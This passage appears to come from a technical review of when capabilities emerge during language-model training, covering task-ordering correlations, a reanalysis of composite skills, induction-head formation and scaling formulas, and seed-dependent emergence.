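The suite does include tasks that never emerged. Liu and colleagues report that composites involving reversal usually stayed at zero throughout training, and 12 of the 38 composites require spelling a word backwards. If only those 12 tasks never emerged, the formula gives a correlation of 0.34, far below the reported 0.81. If the two models did not agree at all on timing, 44% of the tasks would have to be missing from both to produce 0.81. Ranking the missing tasks last in both models therefore probably accounts for part of the correlation but not all of it. Recalculating the correlation over only the tasks that emerged in both models would show how much.

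The shared last place can also lower the correlation. Suppose a large model learns all ten tasks, and a small model learns the first four in the same order and no others. The two orders don't conflict, but ρ is 0.89 rather than 1, because the other six tasks are tied in the small model's order and ranked separately in the large model's. This may be one reason small and large models agreed less at the 80% mark, which small models reach on fewer tasks.

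More sophisticated methods would not help much here. Hutson and Yu (2026) note in *A Permutation Test for a Modified Spearman's Rank Correlation Using Martingale-Residual Ranks* that a rank correlation is much harder to construct when some events are right-censored, meaning that they had not happened when observation stopped. They replace each time with a residual and rank the residuals. The residual is 1 if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, minus the estimated cumulative hazard (the accumulated risk of the event) up to that time. Ties are rare in medical data because observation usually stops at a different time for each patient. But a training run stops at the same time for every task, so all the missing tasks would have the same residual and still tie for last place.

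Hutson and Yu also warn that, with censoring, their coefficient can be used to test for an association but does not estimate the correlation that complete data would have shown. Liu and colleagues report that all 45 of their correlations pass an ordinary test for association, with p-values below one in ten million. But agreement about which tasks are too hard would be enough to pass that test.

### Agreement under relative thresholds

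The mean correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.53 with a relative threshold of 50%, and to 0.50 with a relative threshold of 80%. Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2 13B had the lowest correlation at both thresholds, 0.09 at 50% and 0.08 at 80%.

Liu and colleagues suspect that weak models with low best scores are responsible. They add that a stronger model might never meet the same criterion, but by their definition every model meets it by the time it reaches its best score.

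If weak models were the main cause, agreement should fall most when a weak model is paired with a strong one, and much less when both are strong. The pairwise results in the appendix can be used to check this. In the table below, "large" means OLMo-2 7B and 13B, OLMo-3 7B, Amber and Crystal, and "small" means OLMo-2 1B, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The averages in the first three rows are calculated from the published correlations.

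| Pairs | Number | Absolute, 50% | Relative, 50% | Absolute, 80% (three in a row) | Relative, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large models | 10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One small, one large | 15 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Two Pythia models | 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| All pairs | 36 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

At the 50% mark, agreement between large models fell by 0.33, almost as much as agreement between small and large models (0.37). The correlation between Amber and Crystal, which have the same number of parameters, dropped from 0.91 to 0.49. Weak models therefore cannot be the main cause of the drop at this mark. They may matter more at 80%, where agreement fell by 0.34 between small and large models and by 0.23 between large ones.

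Tasks that a model never learns offer a better explanation, since even the large models have some. Under an absolute threshold, these tasks tie for last place in every model, but a relative threshold gives each of them an emergence point. For a flat curve like A in the previous section, that point is the first checkpoint. If the model gets one of 20 questions right by luck at a single checkpoint, its best score on the task is 5% and the task's emergence point is that checkpoint. Because that point is set by chance, there is no reason for two models to share it, however strong they are.

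The drop from 0.86 to 0.53 could therefore have two causes. Relative thresholds assign random dates to tasks the models cannot do, and they remove the shared last place that had raised ρ. Comparing the two definitions only on tasks that both models learned well would remove both effects. If the relative threshold still produced less agreement on those tasks, the models would differ in how they progress from partial to full competence, which would be a more interesting result than noise on tasks they cannot do.

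The relative threshold at the 50% mark hardly increased disagreement among the three Pythia models, although two of them are among the weakest in the study. The three were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, so their learning curves may share even accidental features. This explanation is a guess, since there are only three pairs to compare.

### Predicting the shape and the height of a curve

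Liu and colleagues also tried to predict a composite task's whole learning curve without using any of its scores. They represented each task by a function vector, which is an average of the model's internal activations when it answers correctly. They then predicted the composite's curve from the curves of other tasks, relying most on tasks whose vectors were similar to the composite's.

They judged the predictions with two measures, one similar to slope and the other to level. The squared correlation, R², compares the shapes of the predicted and actual curves and ignores any constant gap between them. The mean absolute error measures the gap in height. When the predictions used all the other tasks, each model's average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, and its average error was between 7 and 20 points.

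Error and R² gave different results when the researchers based the predictions on simple tasks alone. The error grew in all nine models, by 13.5 points on average, but R² improved in two of them. For OLMo-2 13B, R² rose from 0.84 to 0.86 while the error went from 10 to 24 points. The simple tasks were enough to predict when that model's scores on composite tasks would rise and fall, but not how high they would be. Liu and colleagues conclude from the errors that composite tasks share something that their simple parts do not capture.

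This method needs correct answers to the composite task to construct a function vector, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a skill but could not forecast one that the model does not yet have.

### Composites and their parts

The second half of the hypothesis is that composites emerge after their parts. Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composites emerged no earlier than any of their parts. Another 19 emerged before one part, and 3 before both. The suite has only 38 composites, and the paper does not explain why the count here is 76, exactly twice that number.

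The rule that a composite emerges no earlier than its two parts held in 54 of 76 cases, or 71%. If the three emerged in random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time, but comparing 71% with a third overstates the evidence because "no earlier" includes ties. Most of the tasks that involve reversal never emerge, so they count as last and cannot violate the rule. A composite that crosses the threshold between the same two checkpoints as its parts also counts in favour of the hypothesis.

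The exact-match arithmetic described earlier can also make a composite skill appear to emerge after its parts. If a model performs each of two independent steps with 85% accuracy, its accuracy on the composite is about 72%. Both steps then pass an 80% threshold but the composite does not, even if the model learned the steps and how to combine them at the same time.

Composites are harder than most simple tasks, so models would tend to learn them later even if the simple tasks were not their parts. To show that the parts themselves matter, researchers have to compare a composite's parts with simple tasks that are not its parts, as the September 2026 reanalysis did.

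### Seven measures on the released learning curves

The reanalysis used the project's public accuracy scores for OLMo-2 1B and 7B, Amber, and Pythia-6.9B, the last of which is not in the original paper. It used two lists of tasks. The main list has 29 tasks, 20 of them composites, and follows the original project's code on which simple tasks are parts of which composites. The second has 27 tasks, 17 of them composites, and follows the labels in the project's dataset registry. The lists differ mainly in how they treat reversal, which has no simple task of its own in the registry.

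For each task and model, the reanalysis calculated seven emergence measures:

- five absolute thresholds, at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%
- the steepest step, after averaging each score with the next one
- the area under the curve, with a larger area counting as earlier emergence.

A threshold date is undefined if the score never reaches the threshold. The steepest step is undefined if a curve has fewer than four checkpoints or never rises. If a model has an undefined date for either of two tasks, or the same date for both, the analysis leaves that model out when ordering them. It does not put tasks with undefined dates in a shared last place.

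These rules avoid inflated agreement but discard a lot of data. The main list has 46 pairs of a composite and one of its parts. Only 11 to 17 were usable at each threshold, and 31 with the steepest step. All 46 were usable with the area, because every curve has one. However, if a model never learns either task in a pair, both areas are close to zero, and noise can determine which is larger.

To measure agreement about two tasks, the reanalysis checked whether each pair of models learned the tasks in the same order. Four models form six pairs. If three models learn one task first and the fourth learns the other task first, three of the six pairs agree and the score is 0.5. If all four learn the tasks in the same order, the score is 1.

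The average scores for the main list show why a simple comparison would mislead.

| Kind of task pair | Steepest step | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| A composite and one of its parts | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Two simple tasks | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| A composite and a simple task it does not contain | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The order in which two tasks are learned is more consistent across models when one task is a composite and the other is one of its parts than when both are simple. This was true of all seven measures on the main list. But the order is also highly consistent for a composite and a simple task it does not contain, so most of the apparent evidence for a curriculum comes from comparing a hard task with an easy one.

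### The matched comparison

The matched comparison holds the composite fixed. Take the gerund in capitals as an example, with invented scores:

1. Score the models' agreement on the order of the composite and each of its parts. Suppose this is 1.0 for forming the gerund and 0.5 for capitalising, an average of 0.75.
2. Do the same for the composite and each simple task that it does not contain, such as forming the plural. Suppose the average is 0.80.
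3. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives −0.05.
4. Repeat for every composite with usable pairs of both kinds, and average the differences, giving each composite equal weight.

A positive result means models are more consistent with each other on a composite's own parts than on other simple tasks. The ranges in the table show the middle 95% of results when the reanalysis repeatedly redrew the set of composites at random.

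| Measure | Task list | Composites | Average difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest step | Main | 17 | −0.068 | −0.175 to +0.033 |
| Steepest step | Registry | 12 | −0.103 | −0.228 to −0.011 |
| Area under the curve | Main | 20 | +0.029 | −0.035 to +0.093 |
| Area under the curve | Registry | 17 | +0.084 | −0.031 to +0.209 |

Models agreed less about a composite's own parts than about other simple tasks when measured by the steepest step, and slightly more when measured by the area, although both ranges included zero. The five thresholds also gave small positive differences, from +0.015 to +0.086 on the main list, but each covered only nine composites and all their ranges included zero. The steepest step was the only measure with a negative result on either list.

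Very few tasks contribute to the averages. With the steepest-step measure, the difference was exactly zero for 13 of the 17 composites on the main list, so the other four produced the entire −0.068. With the area measure, the difference was zero for 11 of 20.

Some of the composites were also not composite. Lowercasing an English plural that is already lowercase changes nothing, so that "composite" is the same task as its part. Any difference between their emergence points comes from noise, partly because the project's code drew new example questions for composites at every checkpoint. Each list had six such tasks, and removing them did not reconcile the two measures. The area differences were then +0.040 and +0.044, and the steepest-step differences were −0.124 and −0.130.

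### Which came first

The reanalysis also counted how often the models learned a part before its composite, as the hypothesis predicts. The agreement score can't test this, because the models would score a perfect 1 even if all four learned the composite first.

With thresholds and the main list, parts emerged no later than their composites in 63% to 69% of cases, close to the original 71%, but these figures again include ties. Among cases with a clear order, the part came first in only 25% to 28%. The steepest step gave a similar figure, 25% of 87 cases, while the area put the part first in 62% of 178 cases. Whether composites usually come before or after their parts therefore depends on whether emergence is measured by the steepest step or the area.

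The reversals behind the low figures were concentrated in tasks such as giving the first letter of a text, where the simple version accepts a narrower form of answer than the composite. At one OLMo-2 checkpoint, the model scored 81% on giving the first letter as a capital and 7% on giving the first letter alone. A model that can do the composite clearly has the underlying skill, which the simple test failed to detect. The low figures therefore don't mean that models learn to combine skills before they have them. All three cases in which Liu and colleagues found a composite emerging before both parts also involved the first-letter task.

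### Why checkpoint spacing affects the steepest step

The steepest step in the reanalysis is the largest rise from one smoothed score to the next, regardless of how much training lies between them. Each smoothed score is the average of two neighbouring scores, so the difference between two successive smoothed scores is

(aᵢ₊₁ + aᵢ₊₂)/2 − (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2 = (aᵢ₊₂ − aᵢ)/2

where aᵢ is the score at checkpoint i. The measure therefore finds the pair of successive intervals over which the score rose most, which favours long intervals, as with curve D earlier.

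The four models were saved on different schedules. Amber and Pythia checkpoints are roughly evenly spaced, but OLMo-2 checkpoints are close together early in training and far apart later. Suppose a score rises steadily by 20 points between training steps 1,000 and 3,000, and by 30 points between 40,000 and 80,000. The early rise is more than 13 times as fast per training step, but if each period covers two intervals between checkpoints, the steepest step (the largest gain between consecutive checkpoints) will be in the later period. With a checkpoint every 20,000 training steps, the whole early rise would fall in the first interval, which would then be the steepest step. Two models with identical learning curves could therefore have their steepest steps at different times, and the order of two tasks could differ between them.

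The reanalysis did not recalculate the steepest step per unit of training, so we can't tell how much of the negative result comes from spacing. The result was also fragile. Leaving out OLMo-2 1B changed the difference from −0.068 to +0.022 on the main list and from −0.103 to zero on the registry list. Even the unmatched comparison depended on weighting. The steepest-step gap between composite–part pairs and pairs of simple tasks was +0.278 when every task pair counted equally, but +0.017 when pairs were weighted by their number of model comparisons. Two-thirds of the composite–part pairs had only one comparison between two models.

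The area was steadier, with a matched difference that stayed positive whichever model the reanalysis left out (+0.012 to +0.068 on the main list). The standard calculation weights every interval between checkpoints equally, so checkpoint spacing can affect the area too. When the reanalysis weighted intervals by training steps instead, no more than 3% of task pairs changed order in any model. The matched difference stayed positive but rose from +0.029 to +0.061, so the effect is small relative to the influence of analysis choices.

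### How far the reanalysis counts against the original claim

The reanalysis gives little reason to doubt that models learn skills in a similar order. By the area measure, two models learned a pair of simple tasks in the same order 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the thresholds, the figure was 58% to 87%. The threshold results are useful support for Liu and colleagues because the reanalysis excluded every task that never crossed the threshold, so the agreement can't come from ranking those tasks last in both models. But each threshold result uses only 19 to 27 task pairs, and with one training run per model, the results don't show how much the order would vary between random seeds.

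The reanalysis weakens the claim that composites emerge late because they depend on their parts. General difficulty would produce much the same pattern, and the matched comparison found no clear sign of an additional effect from dependence on parts, though it could easily have missed one. By the area measure, agreement about composites and unrelated simple tasks was already 0.86, so agreement about composites and their own parts could be at most 0.14 higher. The seven measures were not part of an externally preregistered plan, and the parts differ from the other simple tasks in difficulty, answer format and how often they appear in training data. The reanalysis therefore reports its steepest-step results as exploratory and its area results as descriptive.

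More learning curves of the same kind would narrow the ranges but not remove those differences. A more direct test would be to train one model on data with few examples of a particular simple skill and a second model on the full data. If composite skills depend on their parts, the first model should learn composites that use the simple skill later than the second model does, and this delay should be longer than for equally difficult composites that don't use it.

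## Induction heads: when they form and how steeply

Liu and colleagues worked with finished training runs, so they could compare when skills emerged but could not change the conditions that affected the timing. Researchers can change those conditions when they study induction heads, which are small mechanisms for continuing repeated text. Induction heads form early in training and appear even in two-layer models, so the experiments need little compute. The results suggest that when a rise starts and how steep it is have partly separate causes.

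### What an induction head does

Given text of the form "A B ... A", an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which an induction head would continue with "sat on the mat".

The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" carries a record that "cat" came before it. When "cat" appears again, the second head, the induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "sat". This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It also causes predictable mistakes. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs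 Potter" once the heads had formed, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

Researchers detect these heads with the prefix-matching score. They show the model a sequence of tokens twice in a row, chosen at random so that the model can't do well by remembering common phrases. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed it in the first copy, then take the average. A perfect induction head would score 1. With a sequence of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01. A model's score is the highest score among its heads.

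In the models with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. During the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Their advantage in predicting the 500th token of a passage over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough for the mechanism, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. Changing when the heads form gives better evidence that their formation caused the improvement.

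### Finding the start and the slope

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider applied the three-segment fit described earlier to each model's prefix-matching scores. The segments represent the flat stretch before the heads form, the rise, and the plateau. The fit extends the single elbow that Snell and colleagues used:

score = a + s₁t + (s₂ − s₁) max(t − k₁, 0) + (s₃ − s₂) max(t − k₂, 0)

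Here k₁ and k₂ are the times at which the lines join, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the slopes of the lines. The emergence point is k₁, and the slope of the rise is s₂.

Two invented runs show why it helps to estimate the emergence point and the slope separately. Both stay at 0.02 for 3,000 updates and then rise in a straight line to 0.80, the first by update 5,000 and the second by update 7,000. The fit puts the emergence point at update 3,000 for both runs, and the second run's slope is half the first's. With an absolute threshold of 0.5, the first run emerges at update 4,231 and the second at update 5,462. From these threshold dates alone, a researcher could not tell whether the second run had started later or risen more slowly.

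The paper lists two rules from earlier work, the sharpest slope and the first threshold crossing. It attributes the first to *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, but that paper actually uses the sharpest bend, as noted earlier. Its formula picks the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score and Δ is a fixed interval. This rule would also date both invented runs to update 3,000. The steepest slope would not give a single date for either, because each rise is equally steep throughout.

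The sharpest bend is sensitive to noise because it combines three scores and counts the middle one twice. If the scores' errors are independent, the error in the result is √6, or about 2.4, times the error in one score. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used a threshold instead to reduce the influence of small fluctuations. The three-line fit also limits the effect of any one score because it uses every checkpoint, but it assumes the curve rises only once.

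Aoyama and Wilcox needed to know when specialised heads form to settle a question about human reading. A language model's predictions can help estimate how long people spend on each word. Earlier research found that Pythia models do this best after about 2 billion tokens and then stop improving or get worse. Pythia models all have the same batch size, so this peak might have depended on the token count itself or on something else that happened at that point. Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with various batch sizes and found that the peak moved with the formation of the heads in three of the four sets of reading data. The heads formed at around 64 million tokens in the GPT-2 models they examined most closely.

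### What changes the start and what changes the slope

For their main experiments, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, and saved 30 checkpoints per run. They varied three things:

- batch size, the number of text passages in each update, from 4 to 512
- context size, the number of tokens in each passage, from 4 to 2,048
- the share of passages in which some pair of neighbouring tokens occurred more than once.

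The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between each of these and the two quantities from the fit. The numbers of runs are inferred from the paper's settings and p-values.

| What increased | Runs | Emergence point, in updates | Slope of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 8 | −1.0 (p < 0.001) | 0.29 (p = 0.49) |
| Context size | 7 | −1.0 (p < 0.001) | 1.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Share of passages with repeated pairs | 7 | −0.64 (p = 0.12) | 0.93 (p = 0.002) |

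Larger batches made the heads form after fewer updates but had no clear effect on the slope. More repetition made the rise steeper but had no clear effect on when it started. Longer contexts made the rise both earlier and steeper. The researchers attribute the earlier start to the number of tokens in each update, which increases with both batch size and context length. They attribute the steeper rise to repeated pairs, since longer contexts contain more of them.

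The evidence that some effects exist is stronger than the evidence that others don't. With seven runs, ρ needs an absolute value of about 0.79 or more to pass the usual significance test, so a value of −0.64 doesn't rule out a strong tendency for the heads to form earlier with more repetition. Batch size could similarly have a moderate effect on slope that eight runs are too few to detect. Each setting in the table was also run with only one random seed.

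Other experiments show that the choice of training data can affect timing. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who gave some tokens more weight than others when training a 3-million-parameter model. By changing these weights, they could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

A steep rise can happen without a sudden cause in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) identified the training examples that contributed most to induction heads and found that they were spread evenly across the run, even though the induction score jumped. The researchers also moved influential examples from earlier and later in training into the period of the jump, and both sets helped the heads form more than random examples did.

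### Predicting the emergence point

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider also fitted a formula for the number of updates, U, before the heads begin to form:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, C is the context size, and T is a constant equal to e^13.26, or about 574,000. The fit used 35 models, including six from the Pythia family.

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, B^0.37 is 2.79 and C^0.62 is 73.5. Their product is 205, so the formula predicts about 2,800 updates. For a batch of 512 and the same context, B^0.37 is 10.06 and the product is 739, so the formula predicts about 780 updates.

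| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,210 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 407 million |

The observed values are averages over three random seeds. Calculating them meant assuming that the paper's emergence points, such as 3.507, are base-10 logarithms of the number of updates, since the heads can't form in only three and a half updates.

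The formula is less accurate for some other settings. With a batch of 16, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should reduce the number of updates by 35%, but it reduced them by only 11%. Random variation between seeds is much too small to explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the formula may stop working for long contexts. Longer passages provide more repetition, but they also make the earlier occurrence harder to find among other tokens, and the second effect may eventually outweigh the first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slowed the heads' emergence, as did Zucchet and colleagues (2025) on an artificial recall task.

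The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because both counts multiply the number of updates by the known number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. When the researchers predicted updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still good for a formula with two variables, both known before training begins.

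Between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, model size had no detectable effect on how many updates induction heads took to form. The confidence interval for a tenfold increase in size runs from 26% fewer updates to 33% more.

Models whose induction heads formed earlier did not always end up better. As batch size increased from 4 to 64, the heads formed after fewer updates and the final loss on new text fell. Beyond 64, the heads still formed slightly earlier, but the loss rose.

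### Why counting tokens reverses the direction

The larger batch in the table reaches the emergence point after 3.6 times fewer updates but 8.9 times more tokens.

The number of tokens, N, is the number of updates multiplied by the tokens in each update, B × C. Multiplying the formula for U by B × C gives

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The exponents of B and C are negative in the formula for updates but positive in the formula for total tokens. Doubling the batch size doubles the tokens per update but reduces the required updates by only 23%, so the total rises by 55%. Doubling the context also doubles the tokens per update but reduces the updates by 35%, so the total rises by 30%.

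Switching from updates to tokens can change the slope as well. If two runs rise equally fast per update but one uses 32 times as many tokens per update, that run's curve is 1/32 as steep per token as the other's. On a logarithmic axis, the switch shifts each curve sideways without changing its slope. The paper's emergence points appear to be logarithms, so the researchers probably fitted their lines on a logarithmic axis. If so, their result for batch size and slope also holds in tokens.

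Which of two rises is steeper can depend on whether the axis is logarithmic, as with curves B and C. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked attention sinks, which are heads that direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Xu describes their growth as gradual in Pythia 1B and as a sharp transition in OLMo 1B. In Pythia, they rose from 11% to 46% of all heads between about 6 and 80 billion training tokens, and in OLMo from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion. OLMo's rise was more than five times as steep per doubling of training tokens (54 percentage points against 10), but Pythia's was slightly steeper per billion tokens (0.48 points against 0.43).

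### Measuring attention or measuring output

The prefix-matching score measures attention inside the model. Researchers can instead test whether the model outputs B after "A B ... A", but the capability may then appear to emerge later in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found that accuracy on this test began to rise slightly later than the prefix-matching score. Accuracy is all-or-nothing, like exact match, so a model that moves B from last place to second among 50,257 tokens still scores zero. With a batch size of 512, the model appeared to have failed to learn the task when measured by accuracy, although the average rank of the correct token had improved abruptly.

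The choice of score also changes the formula. When it is fitted to accuracy, the exponents are 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size, so increasing the batch from 16 to 512 would reduce the number of updates by a factor of nearly 8 instead of 3.6.

Output scores can also show a capability late because of the readout, the final step, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible token. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 steps of training. The model's own readout scored "is" above "are", but the readout from the end of training, applied to the same internal state, scored "are" above "is". The internal state contained information about the grammar that the output did not yet show.

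He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1.2 to 3.3 billion tokens. This overlaps with when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. When He and colleagues trained small models with a higher learning rate for the readout alone, the gap between internal information and output closed sooner. They did not test induction, but their results suggest that dating a capability to this period from the model's output could partly reflect how the readout developed.

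### Runs in which no heads form

With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, the models never formed induction heads. Their prefix-matching scores could still look high, because each head divides its attention among few tokens. Attention spread evenly over four tokens, for example, gives a score of 0.25. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider simulated random attention and found that a score is clearly above chance only if it reaches 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. A single threshold for all context sizes would therefore be misleading.

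The researchers left these three runs out of the plot of emergence points and slopes, along with a run in which only 30% of passages contained repeated pairs. A run without heads has no emergence point to plot. The correlation of −0.64 between repetition and emergence point comes from the seven remaining runs. If 30% was the lowest share tested, as seems likely, ranking that run last by emergence point would change the correlation to −0.76, which would be significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.03). The apparent lack of an effect on timing therefore depends partly on excluding a run in which the heads had not formed by the end of training.

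To find out how much repetition is enough, the researchers trained 60 more models on artificial text with a context of 64. They controlled two properties of the text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage, and reliability is how often such a token has the same successor as before. The fitted boundary between forming heads and not forming them was

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

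At a frequency of 0.1, heads need a reliability of about 0.37 to form, and at 0.9 they need about 0.16. This boundary does not apply directly to natural text. In 64-token passages from the researchers' web data, the average frequency was 0.17 and the average reliability was 0.07, far below the boundary of 0.30 at that frequency, yet models trained on such passages did form heads. This may be because some passages contain much more repetition than average.

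### Checkpoints that start too late

Public checkpoints often begin after induction heads have formed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider used Pythia because they considered it the only open model family with early enough checkpoints. The first OLMo checkpoint available to them came after about 4 billion tokens, when the heads had probably already formed. If the first checkpoint comes that late, the time of emergence is left-censored, and no fit to the later scores can recover when the rise began or how steep it was.

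Xu's study of three models with about 1 billion active parameters shows how this affects published dates. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct earlier token was at least 50 times its attention to other positions.

| Model | First checkpoint, in tokens | Three induction heads | Five induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion | 6 billion |
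| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | never |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |

The OLMoE date is its first checkpoint, so the heads could have formed at any time before then. OLMo never reached five heads. It ended training with only three, one of which was already above the mark at the first checkpoint. OLMo's date of 23 billion tokens is when the third head crossed the mark, long after the first.

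Even the Pythia date is imprecise, because Xu's main analysis included no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. A separate check at about 2.1 billion found a head well above the cutoff. This agrees with Aoyama and Wilcox, whose threshold put the transition in Pythia at about 2 billion. The formula from the previous experiments gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens, for Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048. These dates are compatible, since the formula predicts the start of the rise, the threshold marks a point partway up, and Xu's rule requires three strong heads.

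Late checkpoints can also mislead about which heads first performed induction. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens had almost entirely lost the induction pattern by the end of training, and other heads had replaced them. The number of induction heads changed little, so counting them would not reveal the replacement.

A later release of OLMo-2 1B only partly solves the problem. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 of its checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0. The first checkpoint after step 0 comes at about 2.1 billion tokens. If OLMo-2 behaves like Pythia, which uses about the same number of tokens per update, the heads begin to form between those two checkpoints. Researchers could then bound when the rise starts, but they couldn't measure the early part of its slope.

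## Capabilities that appear in some training runs and never in others

In the experiments just described, induction heads formed whenever the context was long enough and the text repetitive enough. Other capabilities appear in some training runs and not in others, even when the runs differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the model's starting parameters. A run in which a capability never appears has no emergence point, so anyone averaging emergence points has to leave that run out or give it an arbitrary value. The capability's learning curve in such a run is also flat, like the curve of a capability that is about to appear.

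### Ten seeds at each size

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In their main task, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. They count the capability as emerged if the model's most likely next token is correct at the final checkpoint.

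All ten models with 160 million parameters solved the task, as did all ten with 410 million. Among the smaller models, only some seeds ever learned it. Models of the same size learned it at widely different points in training, although larger models learned it earlier on average. Ten seeds are too few to show that success is certain at the larger sizes, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at each size is 69% to 100%.

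The success rate also depends on how many examples a model has to get right. The result above comes from a single string. When the researchers tried several strings, the emergence points differed between strings. Their analysis of the 410-million-parameter models included only seeds that solved every string, and it lists seven of the ten. The other three apparently failed on at least one, so the success rate is 100% if a model has to solve only the single string and 70% if it has to solve them all.

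When the capability emerged, it did so quickly. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the same research, describes a 410-million-parameter model in which the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6. Probability is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create this jump. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would look just as sudden.

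To find out what had changed, the researchers took attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. Doing this for 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement. They conclude that the model has to learn a few specific attention patterns before it can do the task at all, and that the starting parameters affect when it learns them. A larger model has more heads, and therefore more chances to learn these patterns.

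### What binary search assumes

Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find the first correct checkpoint among the 154 in each successful run. Binary search tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the earlier half if the answer is right and the later half if it is wrong, and repeats. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. It finds the first correct checkpoint only if a model that has begun to answer correctly never goes back to a wrong answer. The researchers say they verified this, but they give no figures.

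Suppose the assumption fails in a run with 16 checkpoints, where the model is first right at checkpoints 5 and 6, wrong from 7 to 10, and right from 11 onwards. The search tests checkpoint 8, finds a wrong answer, moves to later checkpoints and ends at 11. If the model instead stays right through checkpoint 8 and is then wrong only at 9 and 10, the search finds a right answer at 8, moves to earlier checkpoints and ends at 5. Both runs first succeed at checkpoint 5, but the search dates them six checkpoints apart, and it doesn't show in either case that the model went back to giving wrong answers.

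The final-checkpoint rule has a similar weakness. It counts a model that learns the answer and loses it before the end of training as one that never learned it. This can happen with single questions, since the LLM360 K2 model lost some answers it had given correctly in the middle of training.

The assumption is even less safe for individual attention heads. In Xu's three models, the set of induction heads when the mechanism formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. A search for the first checkpoint at which a particular head performs induction could therefore go wrong even if the model's answers never revert.

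### A score that falls before it rises

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies a capability that gets worse before it gets better. Each prompt mentions two people and then one of them again, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the name that appeared only once, here "Mary". The score is the share of prompts on which the model prefers the correct name to the repeated one, so random guessing would score about 50%.

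In Pythia 160M, the score started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose almost to 100%. The model's loss on ordinary text kept improving throughout this dip. The 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models had similar dips, to 29.3% and 36.3%. So did all nine additional 160-million-parameter runs, which varied the seed, data order or starting parameters. The lowest scores in those nine runs were between 14.7% and 36.3%.

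The dip occurs because the model learns to copy names before it learns to avoid the repeated one. In the finished 160M model, one attention head is responsible for much of the suppression of the repeated name. This head gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. When the researchers copied the head's final parameters into the step-2,000 model, the score rose from 31.7% to 68.7%.

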